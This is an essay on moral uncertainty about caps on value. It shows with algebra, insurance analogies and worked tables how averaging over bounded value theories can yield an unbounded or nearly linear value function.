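# Uncertainty about where value is capped, and whether it adds up to unbounded value

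## Theories that cap value, and doubt about where the cap lies

Moral theories differ on how value increases as the amount of good in the world grows. On some theories, each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, however many there already are. On others, additional lives eventually add less and less, and total value can never exceed a certain limit, called the cap. The cap matters mainly for thinking about very large futures, because a cap far above anything in ordinary life makes no difference to ordinary choices.

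A person can be certain that value has a cap and have no idea where it lies. One solar system's worth of flourishing might reach it, or it might take a billion galaxies' worth. If the low cap is correct, the billion galaxies are no better than the one solar system, but if the high cap is correct, they are about 10^20 times better, since a galaxy holds roughly a hundred billion stars. She might average these two comparisons, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is. If the two theories agree about what the first solar system is worth, even a one-in-a-million chance of the high cap then makes the larger future about 10^14 times as good as the smaller. Although she is certain that value is capped, she ends up valuing size much as someone would who thought it was unbounded.

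### Value, gambles and caps

A value function assigns a number to each way the world could go, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The puzzle needs more than a ranking, because it depends on how much better one outcome is than another, so the distances between the numbers must mean something. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) defines these distances using gambles. On this definition, one future is more than twice as good as another if and only if a 50% chance of the first, with near-term extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. Gambles with other odds define the other ratios. If extinction has value 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach has value 1, then a future has value 0.3 when it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of that best future, with extinction otherwise.

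The device works for any moral view whose ranking of gambles satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility theory. These require that any two gambles are comparable, that the comparisons never run in a circle, that no outcome is so good that even the slightest chance of it beats a lesser good for certain, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change their order. Non-consequentialist views can satisfy these axioms too. Someone can also judge a gamble better and still think it wrong to take, for instance because it would impose a terrible risk on other people.

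A cap on value therefore affects how gambles compare. In the simplest capped theory, x units of good have the value min(x, c), the smaller of x and the cap c. If c is 100, a sure 100 units is better than a 99% chance of any larger amount, because the larger amount is worth only 100 and a 99% chance of it is worth 99. When the amounts don't exceed the cap, the gamble can be better. A 20% chance of 100 units is worth 20, which is more than a sure 10. Someone who accepted this theory would be risk-neutral about amounts up to the cap, but once she had reached it she would refuse any risk of falling below it.

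A value function is bounded above if there is some finite number that it never exceeds, and unbounded if there is none. The best-known unbounded view is the linear view, on which each further unit of good adds the same value, but a function that rises with the square root of the amount of good also eventually exceeds every finite number. The matter and energy within humanity's reach are finite, so the value humanity can produce is limited even on the linear view. A cap is a limit that would remain even if resources never ran out.

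The model case is bounded total utilitarianism, as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines it. It adds up the wellbeing of every individual in an outcome, counting zero for anyone who does not exist in it, and then applies a function f that always increases but has an upper bound, so that V = f(v1 + v2 + ... + vn). The paper's example of f is tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards 1. Rescaled as c × tanh(W/c), where W is total wellbeing, it starts out almost exactly linear and flattens out towards c. Value reaches 76% of the cap when W equals c, 96% at twice c, and more than 99% at three times c. A simpler, kinked version is min(x, c), which makes the arithmetic much easier. It is completely flat once total wellbeing exceeds c, whereas tanh keeps rising by ever smaller amounts.

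### Why anyone would want a cap

The first motive comes from an example that appears in both papers. In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Their civilisation is peaceful, the natural world has been restored, and animals and other beings suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume this civilisation stays within our solar system. To many people, it already seems close to as good as things could be. In Forethought's version of this judgement, no possible future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be worth taking over a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

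On the linear view, that judgement is badly wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the feasible value, and one filling a single solar system would achieve far less. They note that even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future would then be vastly more valuable than the guaranteed utopia.

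If the intuition is right that no future justifies the gamble at 0.1%, then no future is more than a thousand times as good as common-sense utopia. Value is therefore capped, but the cap could be anywhere from one to a thousand times the value of that utopia. To show that utopia gets at least halfway to the cap, one would have to refuse the gamble at any odds below 50%, and people lose confidence in refusing well before the odds get that high. The intuition may also be unreliable at this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to the way a person expects one more improvement to make her life nearly perfect, gets it, and then sees how much better her life could still be. They also doubt that people imagining a good future are sensitive enough to its size.

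The second motive for capping value is to avoid sacrificing large sure goods for tiny chances of something vast. If value has a cap c, a chance p of any prize is worth at most p × c, so a sure good worth more than that is always better. Without a cap, a large enough prize can make up for any improbability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this recklessness. They regard a bound on value as perhaps the most natural explanation of why some long-shot bets are not worth making.

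Any finite cap gives this protection in principle, but a high one gives very little in practice. If the cap is 10^20 units, a 1 in 10^15 chance of reaching it can still outweigh a sure 50,000 units. The second motive alone gives someone a reason to believe in a cap but no reason to put it anywhere in particular. Someone moved by the first has a rough idea of where the cap lies, to within a factor of a thousand, but it rests on an intuition she may not trust. So a person can naturally be certain that value is capped and still have little idea where.

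### What a cap costs

The main objection to caps is that they violate separability, the principle that the value of a change does not depend on how much good there is in places the change leaves untouched. In the tanh version, one extra unit of wellbeing adds one unit of value if the universe is otherwise empty, about 0.42 if it already holds c units elsewhere, and about 0.01 if it holds 3c. Beckstead and Thomas object that many great things happening long ago in remote galaxies could not plausibly make it trivial to transform the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty.

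Past value raises a similar problem for bounded views. In one example, a utopia's historians have good but not conclusive evidence that earlier generations also lived splendidly. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive, provided the histories are accurate. The other would benefit only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy has falsified the record. On a bounded view, the second policy can be better, because if the histories are accurate, the world is already near the cap and further benefits add very little value. Some people adopt a bounded view to avoid favoring long shots, but in this case it can require choosing one.

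Philosophers disagree about how much weight this objection deserves. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, holds that the moral importance of a person's wellbeing is independent of who else exists and how they fare. Beckstead and Thomas are more guarded. They allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable and base their case on the dramatic ones. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds their argument from distant space and time instructive but not persuasive. The objection gives a reason to lower one's credence in capped theories, but not obviously a reason to lower it to zero.

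Bads raise a further difficulty. Forethought imagines a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain and asks what risk of a hell ten times as large one should accept for a chance of avoiding both. If the answer is less than 10%, the larger hell is at least ten times as bad, and badness shows no sign of levelling off. A theory with a low cap on good and no limit on bad then makes survival look like a poor bet, because a tiny chance of a universe full of misery outweighs any utopia. Even when bads are mild, a theory must specify whether to subtract them before or after applying the cap. Suppose the cap is 5 units, and compare a future with 10 goods and 1 bad to a future with 5 goods and no bads. If one subtracts first and then applies the cap, as in bounded total utilitarianism, both futures are worth 5. If one caps the goods and then subtracts the bad, the first is worth only 4. One can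 avoid both problems when asking how high the cap on good is by comparing only futures that contain no bads.

### A cap on the universe or on a contribution to it

The separability objection assumes that the cap applies to all value in the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this the most natural form of bounded view, but they also consider capping only the difference that humanity makes. On a universe-wide cap, x is the total good in existence, including any in distant civilisations, while on a difference-making cap, x is only the good that humanity adds.

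If the cap applies to the universe's total value and a great deal of value exists elsewhere, humanity can change that total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth value curve is nearly a straight line. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove similar results for a wide range of theories. With a low difference-making cap, by contrast, the curve flattens within humanity's reach, so this is the kind of cap that fits the intuition about common-sense utopia.

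However, it can rank options perversely. Suppose a coin toss has settled whether the rest of the universe holds 10 units of good or none, and nobody knows which way it fell. One policy adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 20 or 10. Another adds 1 unit if the rest holds 10 and 21 units if it holds none, for a total of 11 or 21. The second policy gives the universe a better worst case and a better best case. Yet with a cap of 10 on the difference made, the first policy has an expected score of 10 and the second only 5.5. Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and many regard it as a serious defect.

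The puzzle about the solar system and the billion galaxies arises most clearly for a difference-making cap, or for a universe-wide cap in an otherwise empty universe, because in both cases the count of good starts from zero.

### Choosing under moral uncertainty

Someone who does not know where the cap lies is morally uncertain, because she could know every relevant fact about physics and population and still not know what a billion galaxies of happy people would be worth. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness in such cases. An option's choiceworthiness on a given theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its choiceworthiness on each theory, weighted by one's credence in that theory.

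Baker illustrates the rule with a person who has one third of her credence in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, and who could tell a lie to avoid a moment of social awkwardness. Suppose telling the truth scores 10 on the Kantian theory and 1 on the utilitarian one, while lying scores -100 and 2. Weighted by her credences, telling the truth scores 4 and lying scores -32, so she should tell the truth, even though she thinks she probably ought to lie.

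The case for the rule rests largely on an analogy with ordinary risk. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. They argue that it would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. They also criticise the obvious rival, following whichever theory one finds most probable, because its verdict can change when someone splits the leading theory into two variants with half the credence each. Doubt about caps makes this problem acute, because a person who spreads her credence evenly over a million possible caps finds none more probable than the rest.

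Applied to two capped theories, the rule gives the following. One unit is a solar system's worth of flourishing.

| Theory | Credence | 1 unit for certain | 20% chance of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 1 unit | 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cap at 10 units | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 1.1 |

The gamble is narrowly better overall. It is a very bad choice if the cap is low, because it risks everything with no chance of gain, but it is worth twice as much as the sure thing if the cap is high. This result assumes a scale on which the theories agree about the value of the first unit. It would reverse if the scale instead made them agree about the total value up to the cap.

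### Where unlimited value might come from

An average across theories can grow without limit in two ways. One requires only a little credence in the linear view. Suppose a person has 99% credence in a cap of 1 unit and 1% in the linear view, on the scale of the table. For any amount x above the cap, the average is 0.99 + 0.01x. This keeps rising with x, and above about a hundred units most of it comes from the linear view. Baker raises this point against anyone who hopes that caps will protect expected choiceworthiness from tiny chances of vast goods. Baker argues that capping some theories doesn't help if a person has any credence in an unbounded one, and that a morally uncertain person can hardly rule out every unbounded theory. Beckstead and Thomas likewise argue that if one uses expected utility theory to handle doubt about values, any credence in recklessness makes one reckless.

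*No Easy Eutopia* gives a worked example of doubt about whether value is capped. Moorhouse and MacAskill divide credence equally among three theories, one unbounded and two with the same upper bound. The person in their example is therefore unsure whether there is a cap, but certain how high it would be.

The other way leaves out the linear view. A person might have no credence in it and take seriously only theories with a finite cap. If her list of candidate caps is finite, the average is bounded too, because value stops rising on every theory once the highest cap is reached. But it is hard to see what would justify stopping at a highest candidate. If a cap at a billion galaxies deserves some credence, a cap at two billion presumably deserves a little, and four billion a little less. If her candidate caps go up without limit, whether the average is bounded depends on how quickly her credence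 falls as the caps rise.

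## How averaging over caps works

We can use elementary algebra to find exactly how quickly credence must fall to keep the average bounded. Suppose a person divides all her credence among the simplest capped theories, each of which gives x units of the same good the value min(x, c), where c is the theory's cap. Every theory values each unit at 1 until it reaches its cap, so the theories differ only in their caps. Her averaged value, V(x), is the credence-weighted average of the values they give to x units.

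Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, separate doubt about which principle of evaluation is correct from doubt about a parameter within a principle, such as how steeply to discount the future. Doubt about the cap is doubt about a parameter, so the theories being averaged are of a similar type, which makes it easier to justify comparing values across them. Dietrich and Jabarian also note that the averaging rule only requires comparing the size of a gain on one theory with its size on another. The theories need not share a zero point, since adding a constant to every value on one theory raises the average for all options equally.

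Here we compare the theories by assuming that they agree on the value of the first unit. Forethought lists this method as "standard value". One picks two outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe, and requires every theory to agree on the difference in value between them. This assumption affects the result, because if the theories agreed instead on the total value up to the cap, V could never exceed that total.

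Beckstead and Thomas give one reason to combine the theories by a weighted sum. Suppose each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, the person does the same, and she follows the theories whenever they all agree. A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not determine the weights, and credences can serve as the weights only once the theories share a scale.

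Averaging the values that the theories assign to a gamble as a whole gives the same number as averaging the values of its possible outcomes, because each capped theory here values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. The two procedures can rank options differently when the theories themselves penalise risk, and Dietrich and Jabarian show that "maximise expected value" then has several readings.

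### Three candidate caps

Suppose she has 50% credence in a cap of 10 units, 30% in a cap of 100 and 20% in a cap of 1,000. The last column of the table gives the value of one more unit.

| Units of good | Cap 10 | Cap 100 | Cap 1,000 | Average V(x) | Next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 0.2 |
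| 500 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 135 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 235 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 235 | 0 |

Up to 10 units, each unit has full value on every theory, so the average rises by 1 per unit. Past 10 units, further units have no value on the theory with the lowest cap. The other two theories together have half of her credence, so each further unit adds 0.5. Past 100 units, further units have value only on the theory with the highest cap, and each adds 0.2. Past 1,000 units, further units add nothing. Each time the amount of good passes a cap, the slope of the average drops by her credence in that cap.

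The average stops rising at 235, the credence-weighted average of the caps. The lowest cap contributes 5, the middle one 30 and the highest 200, so about 85% of the final value comes from the theory she considers least likely.

### What the next unit is worth

The same reasoning works for any number of candidate caps. Under a single theory with cap c, a thin slice of good at level t counts in full if t is below c, and counts for nothing otherwise. Adding up the slices from 0 to x gives min(x, c).

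Now average over the theories. The slice at level t counts in full on every theory whose cap lies above t, and for nothing on the rest. Its average value per unit is therefore the credence that the cap lies above t, which is the exceedance function S(t). Adding up the slices gives

V(x) = ∫ S(t) dt, with t running from 0 to x.

Averaging before adding up the slices gives the same result as averaging afterwards, even with infinitely many theories, because no term is negative. V(x) is finite for every finite x because no theory assigns x units a value above x.

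The next unit is worth the area under S between x and x + 1. If no cap lies inside that interval, S is constant across it and the unit is worth exactly S(x), the credence that x units have not yet reached the cap. If a cap lies inside it, value rises at the rate S(x) at the start of the unit, but the unit as a whole is worth slightly less than S(x). Because S never rises, the curve of V can only bend downwards.

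Actuaries use the same quantity for insurance policies with a maximum payout. If a loss is X and the policy pays at most u, the insurer pays min(X, u). The average payment is called the limited expected value, which Goulet defines as E[min(X, u)] in the documentation for an actuarial software function. Bodoff (2021) counts it as part of the classic actuarial framework, alongside the frequency and severity of claims. *Modeling Claim Severity*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, derives the integral formula, in which the expected payment is the integral from 0 to u of the probability that the loss exceeds t. The formula applies to moral theories if the unknown cap replaces the unknown loss and the amount of good replaces the policy limit.

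The same chapter splits every loss into the part that a limited policy covers and the part above the limit. The expected cap can be split the same way, into V(x) and the average amount by which the cap exceeds x, counting zero where it doesn't. In the three-cap example, 100 units are worth 55, and the 180 still to be gained comes from a 20% credence that 900 more units count.

### When the average has a ceiling

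If an insurer removes the policy limit, it pays the whole loss, so its expected payment equals the expected loss. Similarly, in the moral case, V is bounded if and only if the expected cap is finite, and the expected cap is then V's least upper bound.

One half of the proof is that V(x) never exceeds the credence-weighted average of the caps, because no theory gives any amount of good more value than its cap.

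For the other half, suppose that V never exceeds some number B. Take any finite selection of the candidate caps, and let x equal the highest of them. Every theory in the selection then gives x units a value equal to its full cap. Those theories alone contribute the sum of their caps multiplied by their credences, and that sum can't be more than B. Since this holds however many caps one selects, the sum over all of them can't be more than B either, and so the expected cap is finite. (If credence is spread continuously over caps, the same argument works with ranges of caps.)

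V reaches its ceiling only if some candidate cap is the highest. Otherwise it gets ever closer, and the remaining gap can be very small. In an insurance example from the University of Connecticut (2020), losses follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities that are occasionally very large, with parameters of 3.5 and 250. The expected payment is 99.95 under a policy limited to 5,000 and 250/2.5, or 100, without the limit. A person whose credence about caps followed that distribution would therefore value 5,000 units at 99.95 and no amount at more than 100, even though, for any number, she would have some credence that the cap is higher.

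### Three ladders of caps

Comparing three people shows where the line falls. Each has an infinite list of increasing candidate caps and gives credence 1/2^n to the nth cap, so half their credence goes to the lowest cap, a quarter to the next, and so on. They differ only in how far apart the caps are. Suppose the amount of good equals the kth cap. Each theory up to that point contributes its cap multiplied by its credence to the average. Under the higher theories, which together have credence 1/2^k, every unit still counts in full.

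If the nth cap is 1.5^n, it adds 1.5^n/2^n, or 0.75^n, to the expected cap. These contributions shrink by a quarter at each step and sum to 0.75/0.25 = 3. At the kth cap, V equals 3 − 2 × 0.75^k, which approaches 3 but never reaches it.

If the nth cap is 2^n, each cap adds 1 to the expected cap, so the expected cap is infinite. When the amount of good is 2^k, the k theories that have reached their caps contribute 1 each, and the higher theories together contribute 2^k/2^k = 1. So V(2^k) = k + 1. Value therefore rises by 1 each time the amount of good doubles, and it grows without bound.

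With caps of 4^n, the contributions double from each theory to the next. At 4^k, the theories up to the kth contribute 2 + 4 + ... + 2^k = 2 × 2^k − 2, and the higher theories together contribute 4^k/2^k = 2^k. So V(4^k) = 3 × 2^k − 2. Since 2^k is the square root of 4^k, the averaged value V(x) grows like the square root of x.

| Units of good | V with caps of 1.5^n | V with caps of 2^n | V with caps of 4^n |
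|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.23 | 3 | 4 |
| 16 | 2.72 | 5 | 10 |
| 64 | 2.89 | 7 | 22 |
| 1,024 | 2.99 | 11 | 94 |
| 1,048,576 | 2.9999 | 21 | 3,070 |

Credence halves at each step in all three cases, so whether the expected cap is finite depends on whether the caps grow by less than a factor of two. If the first cap is r and each later cap is r times the one before, the expected cap is r/(2 − r) when r is below 2 and infinite when r is 2 or more. For example, it is 19 for r = 1.9 and 199 for r = 1.99.

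A person can be almost certain that the cap is low and still have an unbounded average. The person with caps of 2^n is more than 99.9% sure that the cap is 1,024 units or less, yet her average is unbounded. Even if she gave 99.9999% of her credence to a cap of 10 units and spread only the remaining millionth over the caps of 2^n, V would still have no ceiling. It would rise very slowly, though. At 10^20 units, the caps of 2^n would together have contributed less than a ten-thousandth of a unit.

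Forethought finds the same structure in a debate unrelated to caps, over how much more value the most efficient uses of resources produce than typical ones. One view might put the ratio at ten, another at a thousand and another at a hundred thousand. Forethought argues that it would be irrational to be a hundred times more confident in the thousandfold view than in the hundred-thousandfold view, and that the same goes for still more extreme views. If so, each more extreme view adds more to the expected ratio than the one before, as with the caps of 4^n, and the expected ratio is infinite. Forethought takes this as evidence against the scales that produce it, because they seem to give too much weight to views with extreme stakes.

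### Caps that value approaches gradually

Most people who believe in a cap would expect value to level off gradually, as the tanh curve does, rather than abruptly stop rising. Baker applies such a curve to choiceworthiness and notes that a person could be unsure where its upper bound lies, but sets that uncertainty aside for simplicity.

The shape of the curve doesn't affect whether the average is bounded. Suppose each theory assigns x units the value c × g(x/c), where g starts at zero with a slope of 1, never bends upwards, and rises towards 1. The slope of 1 means that all the theories assign about the same value to the first small amount of good, and c is still the cap. As x grows, each theory's value approaches its cap, though more slowly than before. The average can't exceed the expected cap, but it can get arbitrarily close, because a large enough x brings any finite selection of theories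 close to their caps. So the least upper bound is still the expected cap, and if that is infinite, the average is unbounded.

A curve with these properties never rises above min(x, c). It also never falls below g(1) × min(x, c), because a curve that doesn't bend upwards lies on or above the straight line joining any two of its points. For tanh, g(1) is about 0.76, so the smooth average is at least 76% of the kinked one at every amount of good. In the three-cap example, switching to tanh lowers the value of 100 units from 55 to about 48, and the value of 1,000 units from 235 to about 187. By 3,000 units, the tanh average has risen to 234, almost the 235 that the kinked average reaches at 1,000.

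Theories with smooth and abrupt caps behave similarly because the slope of g starts at 1 and falls to 0, as an exceedance function can. A single theory that levels off smoothly towards c therefore gives every amount of good the same value as an average over abrupt caps spread around c, with mean c. For example, someone with 42% credence that an abrupt cap lies above c would value the next unit after c at 0.42, the same as on the tanh curve. Uncertainty about where a smooth cap lies is then equivalent to a wider spread of credence over abrupt caps, with the same expected cap.

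### Why the average can lack a ceiling when every theory has one

Someone can, without contradiction, be certain that value is capped and still have an average value function, V, with no cap. Each capped theory has its own upper limit, but V is bounded only if a single limit holds for it at every amount of good.

With caps of 2^n, no number is an upper limit on V. V exceeds 100 at 2^100 units, where it equals 101, and it exceeds a million at 2^1,000,000 units. At each of these points, infinitely many theories have not yet reached their caps. The person is certain that value has some cap, but there is no particular number that she is certain value never exceeds. These two claims are compatible, and only the second bears on whether her average has a ceiling.

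The average can stay bounded even when the theories have no common ceiling. The caps of 1.5^n rise beyond every number, yet their average never reaches 3. For the average to be unbounded, credence must also fall slowly enough as the caps rise.

Beckstead and Thomas describe the St Petersburg gamble, which has the same numbers as the 2^n ladder. It offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, and in general a 1/2^n chance of 2^n. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite. In the moral case, the unknown cap corresponds to the random prize, and the amount of good limits how much of that prize can be collected. Putting 2^k units of good into the world is like playing the gamble with every prize above 2^k reduced to 2^k, which makes the expected prize k + 1.

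## How fast the average grows and when it resembles linear value

An average with no ceiling can still grow very slowly. With the caps of 2^n, a thousand units of good are worth about 11 and a million are worth about 21. On the linear view, a million units would be worth a thousand times as much as a thousand units. So if we know only that someone's average is unbounded, we know little about how she would compare a large future with a much larger one.

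### Unbounded, nearly linear, and linear in the limit

Three properties of V are easy to confuse. V is unbounded if it has no ceiling. It is nearly linear over some range if doubling the amount of good within that range nearly doubles V. It is linear in the limit if V(x)/x, the average value per unit, approaches a positive number as x grows without bound.

If V is linear in the limit, it is unbounded and nearly linear at large enough amounts. But V can be nearly linear over a very large range and still be bounded. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a cap of 10 units and 1% in a cap of 10^12. Between those amounts, V(x) = 9.9 + 0.01x. A million units are worth 10,009.9 and two million are worth 20,009.9, almost twice as much. V stays close to linear from about ten thousand units up to a trillion, then stops rising. Up to a trillion units, she assigns every amount the same value as someone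 who has 1% credence in the linear view instead of the higher cap.

V can also be unbounded without being nearly linear at any large amount. With the caps of 2^n, for example, each doubling of the good adds only 1 to V.

### The average unit ends up worth nothing

V(x) is the area under S between 0 and x, so V(x)/x is the average height of S over that interval. Since S never rises, S(t) approaches a limit p as t grows, where p is her credence that there is no cap. V(x)/x also approaches p as x grows.

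V(x)/x can't be less than p, because S is never less than p. If we choose a small margin, such as 0.001, then S stays below p + 0.001 beyond some amount T. The first T units are worth at most 1 each, and the later ones at most p + 0.001 each, so V(x)/x is at most T/x + p + 0.001. As x grows, T/x shrinks to zero. The same argument works for any margin, however small, so V(x)/x tends to p.

If she has no credence in the linear view, p is zero, and the average value per unit approaches zero, however heavy the tail of her credence over finite caps. V is therefore not linear in the limit.

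By contrast, any credence in the linear view eventually dominates, as 1% credence did in the earlier example. If someone has one-in-a-million credence in that view and spreads the rest over the caps of 4^n, the linear view dominates beyond about 10^13 units.

The proof relies on the standard assumption that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up even when there are infinitely many of them. If someone is sure that the cap is one of infinitely many finite numbers, her credences in those numbers must then add up to 1, so S must fall to zero. Without this assumption, she could treat every whole-number cap as equally likely, giving each one zero credence but all of them together a credence of 1. She would be certain that the cap lay above any amount she considered, so S would be 1 everywhere and V(x) would be exactly x. She would therefore value good linearly despite being certain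 that value was capped.

### Power-law tails

The simplest family of heavy tails has S(t) = t^(−α) for t ≥ 1, where α is the tail exponent and the lowest possible cap is 1 unit. If α is 1, her credence that the cap is above 1,000 is a tenth of her credence that it is above 100. If α is 0.5, the threshold must rise a hundredfold before her credence falls to a tenth of its value.

The first unit is worth 1. Adding the area under t^(−α) from 1 to x gives

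V(x) = 1 + (x^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) if α is not 1, and

V(x) = 1 + ln x if α = 1.

When α is above 1, x^(1−α) shrinks towards zero as x grows, so V approaches a ceiling of α/(α − 1). The ceiling is 2 for α = 2, 11 for α = 1.1 and 101 for α = 1.01. When α is below 1, V has no ceiling and eventually grows like x^(1−α).

| Units of good | α = 2 | α = 1.1 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
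| 10 | 1.90 | 3.06 | 3.30 | 5.32 | 8.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 5.99 | 7.91 | 62.2 | 557 |
| 10^6 | 2.00 | 8.49 | 14.8 | 1,999 | 279,000 |
| 10^12 | 2.00 | 10.4 | 28.6 | 2.0 × 10^6 | 7.0 × 10^10 |

The average is unbounded when α is 1 or less and bounded when α is greater than 1, but crossing this threshold makes little difference at any amount in the table. Even at 10^12 units, the average for α = 1 is less than three times the average for α = 1.1. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 matters far more, multiplying the average at 10^12 units by about 70,000.

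A quick way to compare V with linear value is to double the amount of good and see what happens to V. On the linear view, V doubles. With a power-law tail and α below 1, V is eventually multiplied by about 2^(1−α), which is 1.07 for α = 0.9, 1.41 for α = 0.5, 1.87 for α = 0.1 and 1.99 for α = 0.01. When α is 1, each doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.69, so the proportional gain shrinks towards nothing. (The caps of 4^n behave much like α = 0.5, and those of 2^n like α = 1.)

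A power-law tail comes close to passing this test only if the person takes extremely high caps seriously. Her credence that the cap is more than 10^12 times its lowest possible value is 6% with α = 0.1 and 76% with α = 0.01.

### Tails that fall more slowly than any power

The doubling factor for a power-law tail stays below 2, however small α is. It can approach 2 only if S falls more slowly than any power of t. Mathematicians call such functions slowly varying. Hazra (2011), *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup*, defines a function as slowly varying if multiplying t by any fixed factor makes almost no proportional difference to the function's value once t is large enough. If S is slowly varying, the ratio of a person's credence that the cap lies above 1,000t to her credence that it lies above t approaches 1 as t grows, even though both credences fall to zero.

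Jovan Karamata's theorem, which Hazra states, gives the area under any function that is a power of t multiplied by a slowly varying function. It implies that if S has a tail exponent α below 1, V(x) is eventually close to x × S(x)/(1 − α). The average unit so far is then worth about 1/(1 − α) times as much as the next one, which is twice as much if α is 0.5 and 1.11 times as much if α is 0.1. A slowly varying S corresponds to α = 0, so the next unit is worth almost as much as the average unit, and doubling the good almost doubles the value, although V(x)/x still falls to zero.

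Conversely, if the doubling factor approaches 2, then S is slowly varying. Because S never rises, the second x units are worth at most x × S(x) in total, and x × S(x) is at most V(x). As the doubling factor approaches 2, the second x units become worth almost as much as the first x, so x × S(x) must be close to V(x). The next unit is then worth almost as much as the average unit. Doubling the good barely changes the value of the average unit, so it barely changes S either.

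V can be close to linear when credence is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Suppose someone is sure that the cap lies between 1 and 10^30 units and gives each of the thirty orders of magnitude the same credence. Then S falls by 1/30 each time t grows tenfold. At 10^10 units, the next unit is worth 0.67 and the average unit 0.68, and doubling the amount of the good multiplies V by 1.97. At 10^20 units, doubling multiplies V by 1.94. The resemblance to linear value weakens only near the highest cap, and at 10^29 units the factor is about 1.58. V is still bounded, because no candidate cap is above 10^30 and V never exceeds the expected cap, which is about 1.4 × 10^28.

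She can't remove the ceiling by extending the even spread forever, because infinitely many equal shares would add up to more than 1. The shares must eventually shrink, but they can shrink slowly. Suppose S(t) = 1/(1 + log10 t) for t above 1. Half her credence is then in the first order of magnitude, a sixth in the second, a twelfth in the third and a twentieth in the fourth. This tail is slowly varying, and V has no ceiling. At 10^12 units, the next unit is worth 1/13, and doubling the good multiplies V by about 1.95. The value of the next unit approaches zero, but it reaches 0.01 only at 10^99 units.

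Slowly varying factors also matter at α = 1, where the exponent alone doesn't determine whether V is bounded. Karamata's theorem implies that V is then slowly varying too, so doubling the amount of the good eventually makes almost no proportional difference to value. If S(t) = 1/(t(1 + ln t)) for t above 1, then V(x) = 1 + ln(1 + ln x), which is unbounded but only 4.35 at 10^12 units. Squaring the factor 1 + ln t in S gives V a ceiling of 2.

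### Reading caps off a value curve

An average over abrupt caps can reproduce the tanh curve, or any other value function that starts at zero with a slope of 1, never decreases and never bends upwards. The slope of such a function never rises or becomes negative, so we can treat the slope at t as the credence that the cap lies above t. Adding up these credences from 0 to x gives the average value at x, which equals the original function's value there.

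Light (2026) proves this result in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, which develops methods for comparing risky alternatives. Light's version covers amounts up to a fixed maximum and shows that only one set of weights on the capped theories gives the curve. Within that range, a cap at the maximum can't be distinguished from a higher cap or no cap, so these share one weight, equal to the slope at the maximum. If the range has no end, any slope that remains in the limit is credence in the linear view, so a curve whose slope falls to zero is an average of finite caps alone.

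The starting slope must be finite, and √x is infinitely steep at zero, so no spread of credence gives exactly √x on this scale. But 2√(1 + x) − 2 has nearly the same shape at large amounts. Its slope at t is 1/√(1 + t), which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.5.

The function ln(1 + x) has slope 1/(1 + t) at x = t. Someone whose exceedance function is exactly 1/(1 + t) is 50% confident that the cap is at most 1 unit, 90% confident that it is at most 9, and 99% confident that it is at most 99. She values every amount of good, and every gamble over such amounts, just as someone certain of a single logarithmic theory with no cap would. If both maximise expected value, their choices between such gambles cannot reveal which of them is unsure about caps.

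The logarithmic theorist and the person who is unsure about caps respond differently to moral arguments. Suppose an excellent argument shows that any cap on value is above 100 units. The logarithmic theorist already thought value had no cap, so she still values 100 units at ln 101, or about 4.6. The unsure person now values them at 100.

Moral knowledge would also be worth more to the person who is unsure about caps than to the logarithmic theorist, who has no such uncertainty to resolve. Suppose each must choose between 10 units for certain and a 50% chance of 100 units. Both value the sure option at 2.40 and the gamble at 2.31, so both choose the sure option. But the person who is unsure about caps knows that the gamble is better if the cap is above 20. If she could learn the cap before choosing, her expected value would rise to about 3.18.

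This bears on how seriously to take value curves that flatten without ever levelling off. The forum post *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, which is about *No Easy Eutopia*, gives such views little attention on the grounds that they seem less plausible than bounded ones. That may be right about single moral theories, but someone who has credence only in bounded theories can still get such a curve by averaging them.

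### Theories that saturate exponentially

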